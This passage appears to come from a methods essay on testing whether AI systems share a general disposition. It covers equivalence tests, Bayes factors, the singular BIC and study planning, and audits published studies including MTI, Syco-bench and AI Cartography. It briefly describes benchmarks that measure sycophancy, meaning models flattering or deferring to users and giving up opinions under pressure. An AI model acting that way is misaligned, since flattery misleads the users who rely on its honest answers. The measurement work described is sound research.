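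Beribisky (2023), in *Evaluating the Performance of Existing and Novel Equivalence Tests*, simulated several equivalence tests and found that they controlled false acceptances well but had considerable power only in medium to large samples. Some researchers have called for abandoning equivalence testing. *A Note on Comparing Equivalence Testing with Conventional Criteria* examines whether the published results behind those calls accurately reflect how the approach performs.

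To claim absence, a researcher should apply the test to the *no-factor* model, in which every correlation is zero. If all six correlations among four tasks were 0.3, this model would have an RMSEA of 0.27. With that value as the bound and chi-square from Bartlett's test, a study needs about 37 systems for 80% power. This is about twice as many as for the test of the mean, but the result doesn't depend on the signs of the loadings. The test can still miss a strong correlation between two tasks, because one correlation of 0.59 and five of zero produce the same total misfit as six correlations of 0.3. The customary RMSEA bound of 0.08 corresponds to correlations of about 0.08 and would require about 380 systems.

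Rejecting the one-factor model shows that one factor does not account for all the correlations, but a common factor may still exist. For example, if four tasks all depend on a general factor and two of them also share a tool, a large enough study will reject the model. One factor fitted Ilić and Gignac's ability tests badly, but the final model kept a large general factor.

### False nulls from bad measurement

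Equivalence tests protect against mistaking a non-significant result from a small sample for evidence that no general disposition exists, but noisy scores can still produce a significant result in favour of absence.

In the earlier example of pass-or-fail tasks, running each task only once reduced a true correlation of 0.49 to an expected 0.08. With 93 systems and a bound of 0.3, a researcher would wrongly conclude about 70% of the time that the tasks were practically unrelated. With 300 systems, this would happen 99% of the time, because a larger sample estimates the reduced correlation more precisely.

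Researchers can correct for this by shrinking the bound by the same factor as noise shrinks the correlation. If both tasks have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.15, so the interval must lie within ±0.15. That raises the number of systems needed from 93 to 378. With 30 runs per cell, the reliability in the example is 0.85, so the bound is 0.255 and 129 systems are needed. Adding runs is therefore very worthwhile when the goal is to show an absence.

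Tasks on which every system behaves alike cause another kind of false null. Scores on these tasks barely correlate with anything, even if all the systems share a strong disposition. Researchers who report weak correlations should therefore also report how much the scores on each task varied and how reliable they were.

The tasks may also be unsuited to language models. Meyer and colleagues note that items such as "I like to go to parties" presuppose a body or a will. They warn against concluding from their results that language models lack dispositions, and say that even 56 models is a small sample for studying individual differences.

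### Four temperaments in nine language models

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, is a useful case to audit because it publishes every score. Jeong tested ten small language models on four axes:

- **Reactivity** is how much a model's answers change with the wording or setting.
- **Compliance** is how often it abandons an opinion under five rounds of pressure.
- **Sociality** is how much attention it gives to people's feelings without being asked.
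- **Resilience** is how well its answers hold up under overload, contradictions and false premises.

The main analysis leaves out one model that had no instruction training. Across the other nine, all six correlations between axes were below 0.42 in size and none was significant. Jeong concludes that the axes are "largely independent" and calls this strong evidence for the validity of the system. The claim is not that models have no stable traits but that no general trait links these four. Counsell and Cribbie recommend an equivalence test for this kind of claim, in which a researcher wants to show that one scale is not correlated with another. The 90% intervals below use Jeong's published correlations:

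| Pair | Correlation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity and Compliance | 0.37 | −0.28 to 0.78 |
| Reactivity and Sociality | −0.18 | −0.69 to 0.45 |
| Reactivity and Resilience | −0.41 | −0.80 to 0.23 |
| Compliance and Sociality | 0.33 | −0.32 to 0.77 |
| Compliance and Resilience | −0.23 | −0.72 to 0.41 |
| Sociality and Resilience | −0.05 | −0.62 to 0.55 |

None of the six would pass with a bound of 0.3, or even 0.6.

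Pooling the correlations does not support the claim either, because their mean depends on which end of each axis counts as high. With the published signs, the mean is −0.03, just below the cutoff of −0.02 for nine systems and a bound of 0.3. But Jeong regards both ends of every axis as equally legitimate, so scoring brittleness instead of resilience would be just as reasonable, and that raises the mean to 0.20, far above the cutoff. The published signs are also uncertain, because the three correlations that involve Compliance change sign when recalculated from the published scores. This is apparently because the correlation table counts resistance to pressure as the high end.

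The data contain some evidence against a strong general factor. No choice of directions gives a mean above 0.20. If all four axes had loadings of 0.7 in absolute value, a mean that low would occur only about 6% of the time. With loadings of 0.55, it would occur about 30% of the time, so the results are compatible with a moderate general factor, and the verdict is "undetermined".

Eight of the nine models have Resilience scores between 0.92 and 0.97, and the ninth, DeepSeek-R1, scores 0.75. Without DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between Reactivity and Resilience weakens from −0.41 to −0.15, while the one between Compliance and Resilience strengthens from −0.23 to about −0.42. Because most of the models score so similarly, these correlations mostly reflect DeepSeek-R1 or differences of a few hundredths among the others.

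Jeong draws two similar conclusions elsewhere in the paper. Jeong calls following formatting rules and giving in to pressure "fully independent" because they correlated at 0.002. The 90% interval, however, is −0.58 to 0.59, and Jeong considers whether the narrow range of the formatting scores could explain the result. Jeong also reports no systematic relationship between temperament and model size and takes this as confirmation that the axes don't measure capability. But a recalculation from the published scores gives a correlation of 0.41 between size and Sociality, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.85.

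The paper's claims are more qualified in its limitations section than in its conclusions. The limitations section states that no correlation between axes is significant with nine models and that readers should treat all the correlations as estimates for future replication.

### Other weak correlations between AI tests

Syco-bench measures sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and defer to users, with four tests. One measures how often a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument. The tests were generally only weakly correlated. According to its website, each test may capture a separate aspect of sycophancy, or some tests may not match the concept well. *PARROT* (2025), a paper on another sycophancy benchmark, puts these correlations below 0.3 and draws much the same conclusion. But a single general tendency could also produce correlations this low, since tests that each load 0.5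 on it would correlate at only 0.25. Ruling this out requires testing many systems. With 20 systems, an observed correlation of 0.2 has a 90% interval from −0.19 to 0.54.

The same caution applies to the 61 measures that Zhao and colleagues dropped because their mean correlation across task categories was below 0.3. A sample mean below 0.3 doesn't show that the true correlation is below 0.3. Some of the correlations behind these means may also be very imprecise, because a pair of categories was included even if it had only four models in common.

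Zhao and colleagues come closer to showing that a relationship is absent when they compare models' behaviour with their self-descriptions. Their six behavioural factors were largely uncorrelated with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire. The "energetic" factor, for example, correlated at only 0.07 with self-reported extraversion. They cite a correlation of about 0.30 between self-reports and matching behaviour in people, a natural bound for this question.

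The p-values imply that about 65 models were compared, which would give the correlation of 0.07 a 90% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. This interval is within the bound, so the verdict for this pair would be "negligible". The correlation between the "planful" factor and self-reported conscientiousness was 0.12, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.32, which extends slightly past the bound. Both results assume that the 65 models are independent. If similarities within model families reduced the effective number to 40, the first pair's interval would widen to −0.20 to 0.33, and the verdict for both pairs would be "undetermined".

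## Comparing one factor with none by Bayes factors

With few systems, an equivalence test usually ends in "undetermined" and doesn't show which model the data favor. A Bayes factor does show this, by dividing the probability of the data under one model by their probability under the other. If a battery's scores are four times as probable under the no-factor model as under the one-factor model, that is weak evidence that there is no general factor. A significance test can't produce such evidence, because even a p-value of 1 means only that the test failed to reject the no-factor model.

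### Averaging over the loadings

The no-factor model makes a definite prediction, that every true correlation is zero. The one-factor model predicts nothing definite until someone says how large the loadings might be. A researcher does this with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters chosen before seeing the data. The probability of the data under the whole model is then an average over the prior, called the marginal likelihood:

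$$p(\text{data} \mid M) = \int p(\text{data} \mid \theta, M)\; p(\theta \mid M)\; d\theta$$

θ stands for the loadings and other parameters of model *M*. One way to calculate the average is to draw parameters from the prior many times, compute the probability of the data given each draw, and take the mean. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) used ten million draws for a model with three parameters.

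The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \text{no factor})}{p(\text{data} \mid \text{one factor})}$$

With its best-fitting loadings, the one-factor model never fits worse than the no-factor model, because its loadings can all be zero. But its marginal likelihood is an average that also includes loadings that fit badly, so a Bayes factor can favour the simpler no-factor model. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* stresses that neither hypothesis has a special status in this comparison.

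*On a generalizable approach for sample size determination in Bayesian t tests* explains that multiplying a Bayes factor by the prior odds gives the posterior odds, which can be converted to a probability. If a researcher starts with even odds, a Bayes factor of 4 for the no-factor model makes that model 80% probable. Researchers commonly call a Bayes factor between 3 and 10 moderate evidence and one above 10 strong evidence.

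### One correlation

The simplest case has two tasks. The no-factor model sets their true correlation ρ to zero. The alternative allows any value from −1 to 1 with equal probability, a prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended. *Analytic Posteriors for Pearson's Correlation Coefficient* (Ly, Marsman and Wagenmakers, 2015) derives exact formulas for this and related priors.

Suppose the observed correlation across *n* systems is exactly zero. The data are then (1 − ρ²)^((*n*−1)/2) times as probable under a true correlation of ρ as under zero. With eight systems this ratio is 0.87 if ρ is 0.2, 0.37 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.09 if ρ is 0.7. Its average over all values from −1 to 1 is 0.43, so the Bayes factor for the no-factor model is 1/0.43, or 2.3. The general formula is

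$$BF_{01} = \frac{2\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n+2}{2}\right)}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The table adds some other observed correlations, calculated from the same paper's formulas.

| Observed correlation | 8 systems | 24 systems | 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 for none | 3.9 for none | 8.0 for none |
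| 0.2 | 2.1 for none | 2.6 for none | 1.1 for none |
| 0.5 | 1.2 for none | 4.7 for a correlation | over 100,000 for a correlation |

Evidence for the absence of a correlation grows roughly with the square root of the number of systems, much more slowly than evidence for a real correlation. Even if the observed correlation is exactly zero, the Bayes factor reaches 10 only at about 157 systems.

With eight systems, an observed correlation of 0.5 is slight evidence against any correlation, even though two tasks with loadings of 0.7 should correlate at about that level. If the alternative hypothesis allows only positive correlations, which is reasonable for a general factor, the same data favour a correlation by a Bayes factor of 1.5. Neither result is strong enough to determine whether the tasks are correlated.

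### From two tasks to a battery

For a whole battery, the analysis takes five steps:

1. Write down the models. The no-factor model has no loadings, the one-factor model has one per task, and a several-factor model has more. By the parameter count in Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, two unrestricted factors need 11 parameters with four tasks, which supply only 10 variances and covariances. Such a comparison therefore needs at least five tasks, or a decision in advance about which tasks belong to which factor.
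2. Put a prior on the loadings. If the scoring directions are fixed in advance, the loadings can be restricted to positive values.
3. Calculate the marginal likelihood of each model.
4. Repeat with narrower and wider priors.
5. Report the priors and all the resulting Bayes factors, including the inconvenient ones.

A simplified one-factor model shows how much pooling helps. Suppose four tasks have equal variances and equal loadings, so that all six true correlations have the same value ρ, with a flat prior from 0 to 1. The likelihood then depends on the six observed correlations only through their mean. If that mean is zero, the data are

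$$\left[\frac{(1-\rho)(1+3\rho)^3}{(1+2\rho)^4}\right]^{(n-1)/2}$$

times as probable under ρ as under zero. (This takes the best-fitting variance for each ρ.) Averaging over the prior gives a Bayes factor of about 3.9 for no factor with 8 systems and 7.9 with 24. It reaches 10 at about 36 systems, compared with 157 for a single pair of tasks.

Under the same model, data from very few systems can provide evidence of shared variance. With eight systems and a mean correlation of 0.49, the Bayes factor is about 22 in favour of a common positive correlation. For the invented table of five systems from the first section, it is about 7, which is moderate evidence that the tasks share variance, though not that a single factor is responsible.

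Pooled Bayes factors have the same trouble with signs as pooled equivalence tests. For Jeong's four temperament axes, the Bayes factor for no factor is 4.9 with the published scoring but 1.1 if the scoring of resilience is reversed. (All these figures treat the systems as independent.)

### How much the prior matters

A wide prior on the loadings favours the no-factor model when the observed correlations are small. It gives a lot of weight to large correlations, which fit the data poorly, and this lowers the one-factor model's average likelihood. If the prior allows only small loadings, the one-factor model predicts correlations so close to zero that hardly any data could distinguish it from the no-factor model.

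The table gives the Bayes factor in favour of no correlation between two tasks when the observed correlation is exactly zero. The "bell-shaped" priors come from a family centred on zero that Ly and colleagues call the stretched beta distribution.

| Prior under the alternative | 8 systems | 24 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on the correlation, −1 to 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Bell-shaped, standard deviation 0.45 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
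| Bell-shaped, standard deviation 0.22 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Bell-shaped, standard deviation 0.07 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Flat on each loading, 0 to 1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The flat prior on the loadings in the last row favors small correlations, although it sounds as neutral as a flat prior on the correlation. The correlation is the product of two loadings, and multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1 usually gives a small result. This prior gives the correlation a mean of 0.25 and puts a third of its weight below 0.1. With 24 systems, switching to it cuts the evidence for absence from 3.9 to 1.8, so a researcher should always work out what a prior on loadings implies for the correlations.

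Published studies often report this kind of check. *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, a psychology study of decision making, used a flat prior for correlations and then varied its width over the same range as the first four rows of the table. Wagenmakers, Verhagen and Ly (2015), in *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation*, show that changing the prior can also change what a Bayes factor tests. For example, restricting the prior to one side of zero makes a two-sided test one-sided. They also describe a replication test, which for AI agents could use the posterior for the correlation from a first batch of systems as the prior for testing the next batch.

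Their example is a claim that lonely people make up for a lack of social warmth by taking warmer baths or showers. Nine replication studies with over 3,000 participants had failed to find the effect. The choice among sensible priors makes little difference with that many people, but with eight AI systems it can move the result from "leaning towards absence" to "no information".

A confidence interval from eight systems is no more informative than a Bayes factor, though some readers will conclude that Bayes factors are too subjective to use. Researchers can at least see how much a Bayes factor depends on the prior by varying the prior. Reporting only one Bayes factor from one default prior would be misleading. If the Bayes factor exceeds 3 only with the widest prior, the verdict should be "undetermined".

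### Why the ordinary BIC misleads

Many researchers avoid choosing a prior by using the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which most factor-analysis software prints. In the form that Drton and Plummer use, it is

$$BIC = \log(\text{maximum likelihood}) - \frac{d}{2}\log n$$

where *d* is the number of parameters. The BIC approximates the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so the difference between two BICs approximates the logarithm of a Bayes factor. The approximation assumes that, with enough data, the likelihood has a single peak shaped like a normal curve in every direction.

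That assumption fails when the loadings may all be zero. In the one-factor model, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings, so if three of four loadings are zero, every correlation is zero whatever the fourth loading is. The parameter values that fit uncorrelated data therefore form lines instead of a single point. In models like this, which statisticians call singular, more of the prior fits the data than the parameter count implies, so the BIC penalizes the one-factor model too heavily.

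Drton and Plummer show the effect with a different singular model, a mixture of two normal distributions. When the data came from two distributions, twice the log marginal likelihood (relative to the true distribution) fell by 2.98 for each unit increase in log *n*, close to the 3 assumed in the BIC. When the data came from one distribution, it fell by only 1.62, close to the 1.5 expected from the theory of singular models.

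Drton and colleagues worked out the exact penalties for factor models. If the true number of factors is *r* and the model has *k*, the penalty is generally

$$\frac{p(k+2) + r(p-k+1)}{4}\,\log n$$

for *p* tasks. With four tasks, a one-factor model should pay 4 log *n* if there is one factor but only 3 log *n* if there is none, and the BIC charges 4 log *n* either way. The no-factor model pays 2 log *n*.

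The difference is large even in a small study. If all six correlations are exactly zero, both models have the same maximum likelihood, so their BICs differ only in the penalties. The BIC then implies a Bayes factor of *n*² in favor of no factor, which is 64 with 8 systems and 576 with 24. The direct calculation above gave only about 4 and 8, so a researcher using the BIC could wrongly conclude that the evidence against a factor is overwhelming.

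The correct penalty depends on the true number of factors, which is what the researcher is trying to find. Drton and Plummer's solution, the singular BIC, averages the penalties for every possible true number of factors up to the number in the model. It weights each penalty by how probable that number is given the data, and solves for all the models' scores together. In the example it gives 8.8 with 8 systems and 25 with 24. These values are still large-sample approximations that leave out the details of the prior, and they are for a model with four separate loadings, so they needn't match the 4 and 8, but they are much closer than 64 and 576.

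The singular BIC also did better on real data. Drton and Plummer reanalysed changes in six currencies' exchange rates over 143 time points. A full Bayesian analysis had given two factors a probability of 0.88 and three factors 0.12 under one prior, and 0.98 and 0.02 under another. The ordinary BIC put too much probability on two factors, and the singular BIC came closer to the full analysis. The pattern was similar in random subsamples of 25 to 100 observations, and a large comparison of AI systems includes about 25 systems.

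*Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that, under stated assumptions, the BIC will still select the right number of factors as the sample grows without limit. According to the paper, this does not contradict the work on singular models, which concerns a different target. But a guarantee about unlimited samples is of little use with only eight systems, and the result doesn't make exponentiated BIC differences into Bayes factors.

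The BIC is more reliable when the loadings are clearly not zero, as when comparing one factor with two. In the earlier example, two pairs of tasks correlate at 0.49 within pairs and 0.10 across them. If the observed correlations have exactly these values, the BIC with 24 systems gives a Bayes factor of about 4 for two correlated factors over one. With 8 systems it gives 0.9, which favours neither.

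### Six structures for AI benchmarks

The largest comparison of this kind for AI systems concerns capabilities, not dispositions. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 language models on a public leaderboard of six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. They repeatedly drew random sets of questions from each benchmark and fitted six statistical models to the answers. They compared these statistical models by fit, BIC and accuracy on held-out answers, but did not calculate Bayes factors.

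| Structure | Fit (CFI) | Average BIC rank, 0 to 100 | Held-out accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.31 | 9 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.70 | 11 | 0.87 |
| General factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.76 | 42 | 0.89 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.76 | 57 | 0.55 |
| General factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.80 | 79 | 0.91 |
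| General factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.86 | 100 | 0.58 |

(CFI, the comparative fit index, is 1 for perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

The first two rows come closest to comparing no general factor with one, and both did badly. A Bayes factor only compares the models it is given, so it could strongly favour one factor over none even when neither model describes the data well. This is a good reason to include a several-factor model whenever there are enough tasks.

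The BIC ranked the most complicated model first in every resample, but that model predicted held-out answers poorly. Hardy and colleagues preferred the model in the fifth row, which has a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors. When they shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark, the flexible models often still fit strongly, so part of their advantage came from flexibility alone. Many pairs of questions were more closely related than even the preferred model could explain.

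The leaderboard includes many modified copies of the same base models, so its effective sample is much smaller than 4,000, though still far larger than that of any study of dispositions. A study with eight systems and four tasks couldn't fit most of these structures.

### When Bayes factors and equivalence tests disagree

An equivalence test limits how often a researcher will wrongly declare a correlation negligible, given a bound on what counts as negligible. A Bayes factor compares how well two models predicted the data, given a prior. The two methods can therefore support conflicting conclusions from the same data. The table uses a single pair of tasks, a flat prior from −1 to 1 on their correlation and an equivalence bound of 0.3.

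| Systems | Observed correlation | Bayes factor | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 3.9 for none | undetermined |
| 100 | 0.107 | 4.6 for none | negligible |
| 500 | 0.15 | 16 for a correlation | negligible |

In the first row, the Bayes factor counts as moderate evidence for absence, but the 90% interval, −0.34 to 0.34, extends past the bound. The Bayes factor compares zero with all correlations, including very large ones that the data contradict, so it does little to show whether the true correlation might be 0.3.

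In the last row, both verdicts are right, since the correlation is probably real but within the bound.

The middle row uses the mean correlation of the alignment evaluations from the first section. If 100 systems gave exactly that correlation for one pair of tasks, a flat-prior Bayes factor would give moderate evidence for no correlation, and it would not favor a correlation until there were about 500 systems. This should worry anyone studying weak general factors. The equivalence test's result depends on the chosen bound, since it passes at 0.3 but would fail at 0.2, but the bound at least shows readers what the researcher is treating as negligible.

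A researcher can combine the approaches by comparing two ranges of correlations instead of comparing zero with all other values. *Executive Functions and Emotional Granularity*, a study of mental control and of how finely people distinguish their emotions, compared correlations below 0.20 with correlations of 0.20 or more, because its researchers considered 0.20 the smallest meaningful correlation.

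If the observed correlation is zero and the prior is flat, the Bayes factor for a true correlation within ±0.3 is about 4 with 8 systems and 16 with 24. The probability that the correlation lies in that range is 63% with 8 systems and 87% with 24. The prior probability was only 30%, so the data can raise the odds a great deal and still leave a real chance of a correlation large enough to matter. It is safer to report the probability along with the Bayes factor.

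An equivalence test is the better main analysis for a claim that a general disposition is negligible, because the claim is about size. A Bayes factor is more useful when the researcher is choosing between two specific models, or when the equivalence test is inconclusive and the researcher wants to know which model the data support more.

### Planning a study around Bayes factors

Bayes factor design analysis is similar to a power simulation for significance tests. The researcher simulates studies with and without a planted factor and records the Bayes factor from each one. According to *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* (Stefan, Gronau and colleagues, 2019), this lets researchers aim for a chosen strength of evidence and limit how often the evidence is misleading.

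The table does this roughly for four tasks with equal loadings, using the pooled model, a flat prior from 0 to 1 on the common correlation, and a Bayes factor threshold of 3. It uses a normal approximation for the mean correlation instead of a full simulation.

| Systems | True loadings | Evidence for a factor | Evidence for none | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2% | 63% | 35% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 34% | 16% | 50% |
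| 8 | 0.7 | 79% | 1% | 20% |
| 24 | 0 | 1% | 84% | 15% |
| 24 | 0.5 | 65% | 7% | 28% |
| 24 | 0.7 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

With eight systems, this design works fairly well when the factor is strong. With loadings of 0.5, however, half the studies would be inconclusive, and about one in six would produce moderate evidence for the wrong model. Raising the threshold to 10 would make misleading results rarer, but eight systems would then almost never produce evidence that there is no factor, since even a mean correlation of exactly zero gives a Bayes factor of only 3.9 for the no-factor model.

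*Enhancing experimental design through Bayes factor design analysis* notes that the method requires researchers to specify the primary analysis in advance. For a battery of tasks, that specification must include the prior and the scoring direction of each task.

Stefan and colleagues also cover sequential designs, in which researchers recalculate the Bayes factor as they collect data. This suits AI systems, since developers keep releasing new ones. A researcher could test each system as it appears and stop when the Bayes factor passes 10 in either direction. If there is a factor and four tasks each load 0.7 on it, that could easily happen within the first eight or so systems. If there is no factor, it would typically take about 36 systems, and more if many of the new releases are updates of models already in the study.
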